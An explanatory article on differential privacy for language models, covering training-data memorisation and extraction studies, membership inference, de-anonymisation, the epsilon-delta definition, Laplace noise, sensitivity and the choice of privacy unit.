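# Differential privacy and generative models: the indistinguishability definition and what it guarantees for a trained language model

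## What a model can reveal about its training data

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on computations that use data about people. Roughly, it requires the result to be almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. Computer scientists developed it in the 2000s for statistical databases, so that researchers could, for example, get counts and averages from medical records while protecting patients' privacy. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to generative models, which produce text or images after training on very large collections of examples. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained under differential privacy from the start.

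Most language models are trained without differential privacy, and some can reproduce long stretches of their training text.

### How a language model learns and generates text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The set of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary; Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

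To train a language model, the developer gathers a large body of text, cuts it into sequences and feeds them through the model in small groups called batches. At each position, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. The lower the probability, the larger the error, or loss. For each sequence, the program then computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that describes how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It averages the gradients over the batch and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Large training runs repeat this many thousands of times, often using each sequence only once. A sequence affects the finished model only through its gradient, so limiting the gradient is the natural way to limit the sequence's influence.

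To generate text, a user supplies an opening, called the prompt. The model returns probabilities for the next token, a decoding rule picks one, and the program appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, usually with some restriction. Top-k sampling with k = 40, for instance, discards all but the 40 likeliest tokens and rescales the rest to add up to one. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over possible continuations, and the probability of any particular continuation y₁ … y_T is a product:

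Pr(y₁ … y_T | prompt) = Pr(y₁ | prompt) × Pr(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × Pr(y_T | prompt, y₁ … y_{T−1})

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, which is far more than most tokens of ordinary prose would get, the whole passage appears only about 0.5% of the time. It is therefore strange for a model to give a long passage a high probability. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, prompted the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 with the start of a famous sentence about careless people from *The Great Gatsby*. Under top-k sampling, the exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven. The most likely continuation differed from the novel only in ending with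 an ellipsis instead of a full stop.

### Memorisation and extraction

Memorisation is the encoding of a particular piece of training text in a model's weights, so that the model gives that text an unusually high probability. Extraction means prompting the model until it outputs the memorised text. People often use the two words interchangeably, but memorisation concerns the weights and extraction concerns the output, as Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Extraction implies memorisation because text that comes out of a model without being in the prompt must already be encoded in its parameters, since "there is nowhere else it could be" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*).

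A model can memorise a passage that it would not produce in any realistic number of attempts, so failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability a model assigns to passages from books that were not in its training data, and uses those probabilities as a baseline for text that is merely predictable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds for 50-token passages lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A training passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ exceeds these thresholds, so the test counts it as memorised, even though sampling would practically never produce it.

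Claims of successful extraction need care too. A capable chatbot will repeat a sentence on request, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Short phrases also turn up by chance, so researchers have settled on a minimum of about 50 tokens, roughly 37 English words, for a match to count. In the same 2026 study, the model OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24% as often as those of passages inside it, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length were false positives.

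The strongest results come from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), in which Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with published weights. They slid a window along each book, prompted the model with 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For Llama 3.1 70B, about 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay inside 50-token passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time.

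They then tried to extract the whole book. They gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", used a decoding method that searches for high-probability text, and fed the model's own output back in as the next prompt. They intervened only to insert a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a near-copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, they ran the window test on books published after the model's training had ended. In one such novel, no passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

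*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised perhaps 0.6% of random passages from the book collection in its training data. No model had memorised as much as 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Popular books also circulate online in many partial copies and quotations, which probably helps models memorise them. The *Harry Potter* result therefore shows that weights can hold a very long text almost perfectly, but not how likely a model is to hold a private email that appeared once.

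Low averages can also depend on a strict definition of success. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of Wikipedia sequences that counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when the test accepted small differences in wording. A test that is too loose can overstate extraction. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models given further training on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book they had seen earlier. Cooper, who led the 2025 book study, rejects that claim because the measure counted any run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper accepts as genuine the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words.

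### Membership inference

An attacker may learn private information about a person without recovering any training text. Membership inference means deciding, from a model or its outputs, whether a given record was in the training data. If the data covers only patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Genetics has faced a similar problem. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes studies that published only the frequencies of genetic variants among people with a disease. Anyone who had a person's DNA could in principle use those frequencies to test whether that person belonged to the group. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust ended public access to such figures from the studies they fund.

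The strong attacks on a language model compare it with reference models. The attacker trains many of these on different random subsets of similar data, so that a given record is in the training set of some and absent from others. The attacker then measures the typical loss on that record in each group and checks which group the target model's loss fits better. Training so many models takes a lot of computation, and for years nobody had tried the attack at any scale on language models.

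In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to one billion parameters to test how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so random guessing gives 0.5. Under typical training conditions the attack beat chance but never reached 0.7, and its AUC on the billion-parameter model was 0.553. The attack worked better when records were repeated in training. When a 44-million-parameter model was trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

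That is reassuring about the average record in a large training set but much less so about an unusual one, because a few people can be badly exposed even when the average risk is low. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could infer that a sequence was in the training data and how easily one could extract it, so testing for one kind of leak does not test for the other.

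### Why removing names was not enough

Removing identifying details from data before anyone uses it failed to protect privacy, because outsiders could combine the remaining details with other information. Data holders tried this method for years. In the best-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" records from the state with public voter registration lists. Sweeney also showed that zip code, birth date and gender alone single out 87% of the US population.

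In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, and assured the public that only ratings and dates remained. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that an attacker who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that person's record. Eight ratings with dates were enough for 99% of records, even if two ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov also used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the records of actual people and infer their apparent political preferences.

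Almost everyone in the Netflix data had a unique combination of films, so a few facts about a person could identify them even though no single column did. Free text is riskier because people often mention facts about themselves, and until recently the main protection was that piecing those facts together took a skilled investigator hours.

Language models have removed much of the protection that comes from deleting direct identifiers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 Hacker News forum users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and had an AI agent with web search try to identify them from what was left. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users had not been hiding their identities,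 so the rate is surely lower for careful pseudonymous users. But a developer who deletes names and email addresses to make web text safe is relying on the same defence that failed against this agent.

### Rebuilding a database from its statistics

A data holder who releases no records and answers only questions about large groups can still reveal facts about individuals. Dwork and Roth give an example. Suppose an attacker knows that a certain Mr. X is in a medical database. The attacker can ask how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both questions cover a large group, but the difference between the answers shows whether Mr. X has the trait. Refusing suspicious pairs of questions does not solve the problem, because a refusal can also reveal information and, if the query language is rich enough, no procedure can recognise every such pair.

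Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, showed that adding a little error to each answer is not enough to protect privacy. Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, 1 if the person has a trait and 0 if not. An attacker may ask how many 1s any subset of people contains, and every answer is wrong by at most E. The attacker asks about every subset, then rules out every possible database that disagrees with some answer by more than E. The true database is never ruled out, and the attacker outputs any database that remains.

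That survivor must be nearly right. For the group of people whose true bit is 0, the true count and the survivor's count are each within E of the answer given, so they differ by at most 2E. The true count is zero, so the survivor has at most 2E wrong 1s in this group. The same reasoning gives at most 2E wrong 0s among the people whose true bit is 1, so the attacker gets at most 4E people wrong. If the error never exceeds n/401, the attacker recovers the secret bits of at least 99% of the people in the database.

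Asking about every subset is impractical because there are 2ⁿ of them. Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack that needs only somewhat more than n questions, but it works only when the error is small compared with √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, about the size of the random variation expected from drawing a different sample of 10,000. So errors small enough for a statistician to ignore are too small to protect people's privacy once the questions run into the thousands. Small errors can be enough when there are far fewer questions than people. Overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, a principle Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

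The theorem is about counts. A trained language model is a different kind of release, but it is also computed from data and contains billions of numbers. Anyone who downloads the weights can query the model without limit, and the developer cannot foresee those queries, just as Netflix could not foresee which film reviews its subscribers would post elsewhere.

A workable guarantee therefore cannot depend on guessing what attackers know or will ask. It also cannot promise that nobody will learn anything about a person from the release. Dwork and Roth use the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer may raise the premium as a result, but the same thing would have happened had the smoker stayed out of the study, because the harm comes from the finding and not from the smoker's record. A data holder can control the part that does depend on the record, and differential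 privacy quantifies it by measuring how much one person's data changed what was released.

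## The definition of ε-differential privacy

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, published in 2006 by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, defined that measurement exactly. One of the colleagues, Kobbi Nissim, had published the reconstruction attack with Irit Dinur three years earlier. In the paper's setting, a trusted party holds a database and answers an analyst's questions about it. The paper calls the full exchange of questions and answers the transcript, which is just the answer when there is only one question.

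A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a database and produces an output. It is ε-indistinguishable if, for every two databases x and x′ that differ in one entry, every analyst and every transcript t,

|ln( Pr[T(x) = t] / Pr[T(x′) = t] )| ≤ ε

Here T(x) is the mechanism's transcript on database x, which varies from run to run because the mechanism makes random choices. The fraction is the probability of a transcript on one database divided by its probability on a database that differs in one person's entry. If the logarithm stays between −ε and ε, neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other. For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's entry can make a transcript at most about 10.5% more likely. The maximum factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

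Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, meets this condition. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have committed a minor crime. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who committed the crime says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who did not does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" does not prove that the respondent committed the crime, but the researcher can still estimate the total. If a share p of the group is guilty, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so a result of 40% "yes" suggests that about 30% are guilty.

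The name "differential privacy" came slightly later, from Michael Schroeder, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) recall in the journal version of the paper.

### The modern form

Most current work uses a slightly looser condition. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

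Neighbouring datasets are identical except for one record. Some definitions let the record be replaced and others let it be added or removed, which changes the numbers slightly. S can be any collection of outputs. For a published count, it could be every answer above 100. For a language model, where M is the training procedure and its output is the weights, S could be all the weights that lead the model to complete a certain sentence with a certain person's phone number. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. When δ is zero, the condition is usually called pure differential privacy, and it is equivalent to the 2006 definition. The inequality directly limits only how much more likely an outcome can become, but it has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets in either order, so it also limits how much less likely an outcome can become.

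The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, so it covers people with unusual records and outputs that rarely occur. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arose, what an attacker already knows or how much computing power the attacker has. Public film reviews, which were used to identify people in the anonymised Netflix data, therefore do not weaken it. According to Dwork and Roth, such outside information would help an attacker no more against someone in the dataset than against someone who was never in it.

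Differential privacy is therefore a property of a procedure, so nobody can tell whether a published number or a set of weights is differentially private without knowing how it was made.

### Why the mechanism has to be random

*Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) describes an imaginary company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. It hires a 26th person, Rick, and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can then work out that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000, or $630,000.

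A deterministic algorithm, one that always gives the same output for the same data, can satisfy ε-differential privacy only if it ignores the data and always returns the same output. Suppose instead that it gives different outputs on two databases A and B. If we change A into B one row at a time, the output must change at some step, so two databases that differ in a single row give different outputs. Each of those outputs has probability 1 on one database and 0 on its neighbour. Because e^ε times zero is still zero, no finite ε satisfies the condition. An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities down to those two databases can tell from the output which one was used, and so learn the row that differs.

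Even if a hospital rounds its counts to the nearest hundred, one patient can change the published figure, because 149 becomes 100 and 150 becomes 200.

### Adding noise to a count

So the data holder has to add randomness, and the 2006 paper shows how much, using the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. With scale b, its density at y is (1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b), and its standard deviation is √2 × b. To publish a count, the data holder adds one draw from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε.

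The proof takes a few lines. Let the true count be c on D and c′ on D′. Adding, removing or changing one person moves a count by at most 1, so |c − c′| ≤ 1. The density of a published value t is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|t−c|) on D and (ε/2) × e^(−ε|t−c′|) on D′. Dividing the two gives

e^(ε(|t−c′| − |t−c|)) ≤ e^(ε|c−c′|) ≤ e^ε

The first step uses the triangle inequality, by which the distance from t to c′ is at most the distance from t to c plus the distance from c to c′. Because the bound holds at every t, it also holds for any set of values S, with δ equal to zero.

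Suppose a medical database has 120 people with the sickle cell trait if Mr. X is in it and 119 if he is not, and the hospital publishes the count with ε = 0.5 by adding Laplace noise of scale 2. The probability density at a published value of 122 is 0.092 if he is in the database and 0.056 if he is not, a ratio of 1.65, or e^0.5. At 115, the density is higher by the same factor if he is not in the database. So no published value is more than 1.65 times as likely in one case as in the other. The published count is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time.

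This noise also protects against the two-question attack on Mr. X described earlier. If the hospital adds separate noise to each answer, the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 4, which hides whether the true difference is 0 or 1. Each further answer still reveals some information, and the privacy losses add up, so the two answers together satisfy only ε = 1.

The size of the Laplace noise added to a count does not depend on the size of the database. An error of 6 matters in a count of 20 but not in a count of 120,000, which is why differential privacy suits large datasets. Randomised response is much less accurate than Laplace noise. For 10,000 people at ε = ln 3, its estimate of the total has a standard deviation of about 87, against 1.3 for Laplace noise. But randomised response does not require respondents to trust anyone, whereas Laplace noise requires them to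 trust someone to hold the true data and add the noise honestly.

### Sensitivity

A count can change by at most 1 when one record changes. This maximum change is different for other computations, and Dwork and colleagues named it the sensitivity. For a function f that returns one or more numbers, the sensitivity S(f) is the largest possible value of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes in those numbers, over all neighbouring datasets D and D′. Adding Laplace noise of scale S(f)/ε to each number makes the result ε-differentially private, by the same proof as for a count. Sensitivity depends only on the function, not on the data the holder has.

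Fioretto and colleagues use the average age of 10,000 people as an example. If ages run from 0 to 100, one person can change the average by at most 100/10,000, or 0.01 years. At ε = 0.5, the noise added to the average has a scale of 0.02 years, and the published average is within about 0.06 years of the true one 95% of the time.

Releasing many numbers at once does not always require more noise per number than releasing one. In a table that sorts people by age group, sex and region, each person falls into exactly one cell, so adding or removing someone changes only that cell, by 1. The sensitivity is therefore 1, and the noise per cell is the same, whether the table has ten cells or a million. The same noise causes larger relative errors in a large table, though, because many cells hold only a few people.

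Other quantities have no useful sensitivity. One person's salary can change a total of salaries by any amount, because there is no highest possible salary. The usual remedy is to count any salary above a chosen cap as equal to the cap. A lower cap allows less noise but distorts the total more. Gradients in machine learning have no natural maximum size either, so private training needs a similar cap.

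### Why the bound is a ratio

Cryptographers usually compare two random processes by their statistical distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Requiring this distance to be small for neighbouring datasets is not enough to protect privacy, as a simple example in the 2006 paper shows. A mechanism picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full, along with its position. If two datasets differ only in record 7, the published results differ only when the mechanism picks record 7, which happens with probability 1/n. For a million people, the statistical distance is one in a million, but every run publishes someone's full record. The mechanism fails the ratio test because the output "record 7, with these contents" has a positive probability on one dataset and zero probability on the other, which makes the ratio infinite.

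*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) shows that no limit on statistical distance, however small, gives both privacy and useful answers. Any dataset of n people can be turned into any other by at most n single changes, and the statistical distances add up. If each change may move the output distribution by at most 1/(2n), the distributions for the real data and for a dataset of zeros are at most 1/2 apart. About half the time, the analyst would get an answer that has nothing to do with the data. Any higher limit permits a mechanism that publishes a random person's record half the time. A bound on the ratio of probabilities keeps neighbours close but still lets very different datasets give very different answers. Each change can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, but n changes can multiply it by up to e^(nε), which is very large when n is large.

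Dwork and colleagues use the term "lottery" philosophy for the view that exposing one person in a million is acceptable, and they find it unpalatable. Dwork and Roth are less strict. They accept that a society could weigh the harms and benefits and decide to sacrifice a few people's privacy, but they note that people with unusual records may need privacy most. The lottery at least treats everyone alike, unlike a method that protects typical people and fails the outliers every time.

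### What δ allows

The δ in the modern definition allows a small statistical distance between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets. When ε = 0, the condition is equivalent to requiring that this distance be at most δ. The mechanism that publishes one random record out of n therefore satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n for every ε. For this reason, Dwork and Roth call values of δ around 1/n "very dangerous", and the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

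One reason to allow a nonzero δ is that Gaussian (bell-curve) noise never satisfies the pure definition, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails. Those tails are very unlikely, and a small δ allows for them. Accepting a small δ also lets the data holder run many computations on the same data with a much smaller total privacy loss, which is important when training a model over thousands of steps.

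A positive δ is also why the definition is stated for sets of outputs. Vadhan gives the example of a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset next to a random number between 1 and 1/δ. Each particular output has a probability of at most δ, so the mechanism satisfies the inequality for every single output. It violates the inequality when S contains all of those outputs.

People often interpret δ as the probability of a catastrophic failure. This is the safe interpretation when the mechanism is unknown, but it is too pessimistic for Gaussian noise, where protection weakens gradually and no single draw reveals the whole dataset. A single Gaussian mechanism satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a mechanism with ε = 1.45 at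 δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. Values of ε are therefore comparable only at the same δ.

Near and Darais suggest δ = 10⁻⁵ as a reasonable choice in most cases when converting such guarantees. For a dataset of n = one billion records, that is 10,000 times 1/n. Read literally, the (ε, δ) pair would permit a mechanism that publishes somebody's record in one of every 100,000 runs. Anyone who relies on the pair also has to know that the noise was Gaussian.

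### What ε means to an observer

Suppose an observer knows every record in a dataset except one and wants to know whether Alice's record is there. Call the dataset with Alice D and the dataset without her D′. Before seeing anything, the observer gives her membership some odds, meaning the probability that she is in divided by the probability that she is not. After seeing an output o, Bayes' rule gives

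posterior odds = prior odds × Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ≤ e^ε × prior odds

Under pure differential privacy, no output can multiply or divide an observer's odds by more than e^ε. An observer who starts at 50%, which is odds of 1, can end up at most at e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That is about 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. When δ is small but positive, the pure guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, by Vadhan's interpretation. He also proves a converse, showing that any mechanism which always keeps an observer's beliefs close in this sense must be differentially private, up to a constant factor in ε.

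The definition also limits membership inference directly. Any membership test amounts to choosing a set S of outputs on which the attacker will declare "Alice was in the data". The chance of a correct accusation, the true positive rate, is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The chance of accusing her when she was absent, the false positive rate, is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

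Dwork and colleagues credit this interpretation of differential privacy to Wasserman and Zhou (2010). Applying the same inequality to the outputs outside S gives a second limit, 1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate) + δ. This limit is useful when the first rises above 100% and no longer rules anything out. The table uses both limits and ignores δ.

| ε | Largest factor e^ε | Highest belief from a 50% prior | Highest belief from a 1% prior | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
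|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits. Some mechanisms reach them. In the coin-flip survey, a "yes" raises a 50% suspicion to exactly 75%, the most that ε = ln 3 permits. Others probably stay far below. The attacks by Hayes and colleagues, described earlier, did only a little better than chance against a billion-parameter model that had no privacy guarantee. A high limit therefore means only that the theorem does not rule out a successful attack.

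The same inequality limits how much taking part in a study can raise a person's risk of harm. Suppose Alice has a 1% chance of losing her insurance after a study that left her out. If she takes part, the chance is at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1, or 7.4% at ε = 2, regardless of how the insurer uses the results or what else it knows. Dwork and Roth see this as the definition's main appeal, because the guarantee concerns the one choice Alice can make, which is whether to contribute her data.

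### What an observer can still learn

The limit on belief applies to what an observer can learn from Alice's record, and much less to what they can learn about Alice. Suppose she is the smoker in the earlier example, and the study's finding leads her insurer to raise its estimate of her lung cancer risk from 1% to 10%. This increase is compatible with ε = 0.1 because her record did not cause it. Differential privacy compares the world where she took part with the world where she did not, rather than what the insurer knew before and after the study.

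Dwork and Roth explain that no useful study can keep the stronger promise that its results won't change anyone's view of Alice, because what it teaches about people in general may also apply to her. If someone believes that everybody has two left feet, any accurate survey of feet will change their view of every individual in the population, including people the surveyors never met.

Alice has arguably still lost some privacy. If a survey finds that a trait people keep secret correlates with a visible one, the finding exposes even people who never took the survey, and the definition does not prevent this. Fioretto and colleagues treat such cases as a question about the ethics of the finding, separate from the harm of using a person's data. That distinction seems right, but a differentially private release can still do real harm to the people it describes.

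Vadhan points out that differential privacy is unachievable when the purpose of an analysis is to act on a particular person, such as selecting a candidate for a drug trial. The definition forbids results that depend heavily on one person's record.

### How large ε can be

The definition does not specify an acceptable value of ε. Dwork and colleagues described ε in 2006 as a parameter to be chosen by policy, and no standard value has been agreed on since. If ε is well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, the release is useless because even completely different datasets produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. Theoretical papers usually assume a value around 0.1.

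In its blog series on differential privacy, NIST reported that researchers recommend values of ε around 1, but that there was no consensus on what ε means in practice or how to set it. Near and Darais treat ε ≤ 1 as strong protection in most cases. They note that many deployed systems use values between 1 and 20, and that in experiments the upper end of that range did not always give meaningful protection. They list large values as a hazard but say some may still protect people, depending on the situation. When NIST issued the final guidelines in March 2025, it said that a lack of standards still made differential privacy harder to use well. It gave the example of a software vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be impossible, which no value of ε above zero can justify.

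The case for tolerating a larger ε is that the bound describes an extreme situation. It assumes an attacker who knows every other record, and it has to hold even for the most exposed record. The total ε for a long computation is also often an overestimate, because it adds up upper limits on the privacy loss at each step. The 50% prior is generous to the attacker too. If the attacker starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion that a record was included, ε = 8 allows that probability to rise to at most 0.3%. At the same ε, an attacker who can tolerate only one false accusation per 100,000 non-members will correctly identify at most 3% of members.

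However, ε = 8 places almost no formal limit on an attacker who starts with a decent guess. Any remaining protection depends on known attacks working poorly, and data holders once made the same argument for removing names. This objection seems the stronger argument wherever the guarantee is meant to be a proof. A model trained with ε = 8 may well leak much less than one trained without differential privacy, but the evidence for that has to come from testing, because the theorem alone barely supports it.

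*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2023) proposes a more concrete way for data holders to choose ε. The method calculates an indicator of disclosure risk for each person in the dataset, lets the data holder state preferences about those risks, and finds an ε to match. In a user study, the indicator helped people choose ε. An ε calculated from the data can itself reveal something about the data, so the paper also presents a version that finds and publishes ε under differential privacy.

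Even a well-chosen ε means little without a definition of what counts as a single record, a choice that Near and Darais consider in many ways more important than ε.

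## Neighbouring datasets and the choice of record

Two choices determine which datasets count as neighbours, and therefore what a value of ε means. The adjacency relation determines whether neighbouring datasets differ by having one record removed, changed or blanked out. The privacy unit determines how much data makes up one record. Depending on the privacy unit, a guarantee with ε = 2 may apply to everything a person wrote in the training data or to only a single page of it.

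### Missing, altered and blank records

Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under replace-one adjacency, the datasets have the same number of records but differ in the contents of one. Under zero-out adjacency, one dataset has a blank in place of a record. The blank contributes nothing to the computation but still counts towards the size of the dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists "unbounded" as another name for add-or-remove, where the size can change, and "bounded" for replace-one, where it can't.

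The choice of neighbouring relation affects sensitivity, and therefore the noise needed for a given ε. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva et al., 2023) gives the example of a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Adding or removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to the sum therefore gives ε = 1 under add-or-remove and ε = 2 under replace-one.

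| Published quantity | Sensitivity, add-or-remove | Sensitivity, replace-one | Sensitivity, zero-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of people with a trait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of values from −1 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of gradients, each of length at most C | C | 2C | C |

Replace-one does not always need more noise than add-or-remove. For example, it lets a data holder publish the exact size of a dataset, because neighbours always have the same size, whereas no finite ε permits this under add-or-remove. The last row is the relevant one for language models, because private training limits the length of each record's gradient. If that limit is C, adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Replacing a record can change it by up to 2C, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions.

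A replacement never costs more than twice the add-or-remove ε, because it amounts to one removal and one addition. Let D⁻ be the dataset D without the record in question, and let D′ be D⁻ with a different record added. Applying the definition twice gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D⁻) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) × δ

A mechanism with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ under add-or-remove therefore has at most ε = 4 and δ = 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ under replace-one. These bounds hold for any such mechanism, and a calculation for a specific training procedure often gives lower values.

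A guarantee under add-or-remove adjacency is meant to hide whether Alice's record is in the data, while one under replace-one adjacency is meant to hide what her record contains from someone who already knows it is there. If Alice's employer knows that every employee filled in a health survey, hiding her participation doesn't help her, so the replace-one figure is the relevant one.

Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, tested whether attackers can exploit the difference between the add-or-remove and replace-one guarantees. In one experiment they privately trained the last layer of an image classifier 2,500 times on 500 images, half the time with one version of a target record and half with another. They measured how reliably an attacker could tell the two groups of models apart. The attacker did better than the add-or-remove ε allows, but stayed within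 the replace-one ε.

The strongest attack assumed someone who could set the target's gradient directly, which few real attackers could do. A weaker attacker, who could only insert a crafted record into the data, still exceeded the add-or-remove limit on some models pretrained on public data, but not on a model trained from scratch. None of these models generated text, so the experiments give little evidence of how easily someone could exploit the gap in a language model.

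Most private training software uses add-or-remove, which matches a person's choice to opt out. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that this is awkward for model training because neighbouring datasets have different sizes. Zero-out keeps the size fixed and has nearly the same meaning. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) calls it "an analysis device, not an algorithmic modification" because nobody blanks out a record during actual training.

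The replace-one relation is most demanding in local differential privacy, where people randomise their own data before sharing it, as in the coin-flip survey. Each dataset is then a single record, so any two possible records are neighbours. For text, any two messages must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of outputs, however different the messages are.

*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) shows a serious mistake in one such system, ADePT, which Amazon researchers designed to rewrite users' utterances. ADePT turns an utterance into a list of n numbers, limits the list's Euclidean norm to C and adds Laplace noise. Its designers set the sensitivity at 2C, the greatest Euclidean distance between two lists. But Laplace noise has to match the sum of the absolute changes, which can reach 2C√n. For lists of 32 to 1,024 numbers, the true sensitivity is about 6 to 32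 times the designers' figure, so the noise was far too small for the ε they stated.

### What counts as one record of text

The token is the smallest unit of text to choose. Token-level privacy hides whether one token was "Boston" or "Austin", but a phone number usually takes several tokens, and the surrounding words often reveal a single missing token. Sequence-level privacy hides a fixed-length stretch of consecutive text, with boundaries set by the training program. Document-level privacy hides a whole email or article, but not a fact that the author repeats in other documents. User-level privacy hides everything that one person contributed, including facts that recur throughout it, such as their employer or religion.

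Units can also be larger than a person. Several hospitals might pool patient records, and each might want protection for all its patients together. But private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, and few projects have that many hospitals. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) recommend user-level or larger units whenever possible.

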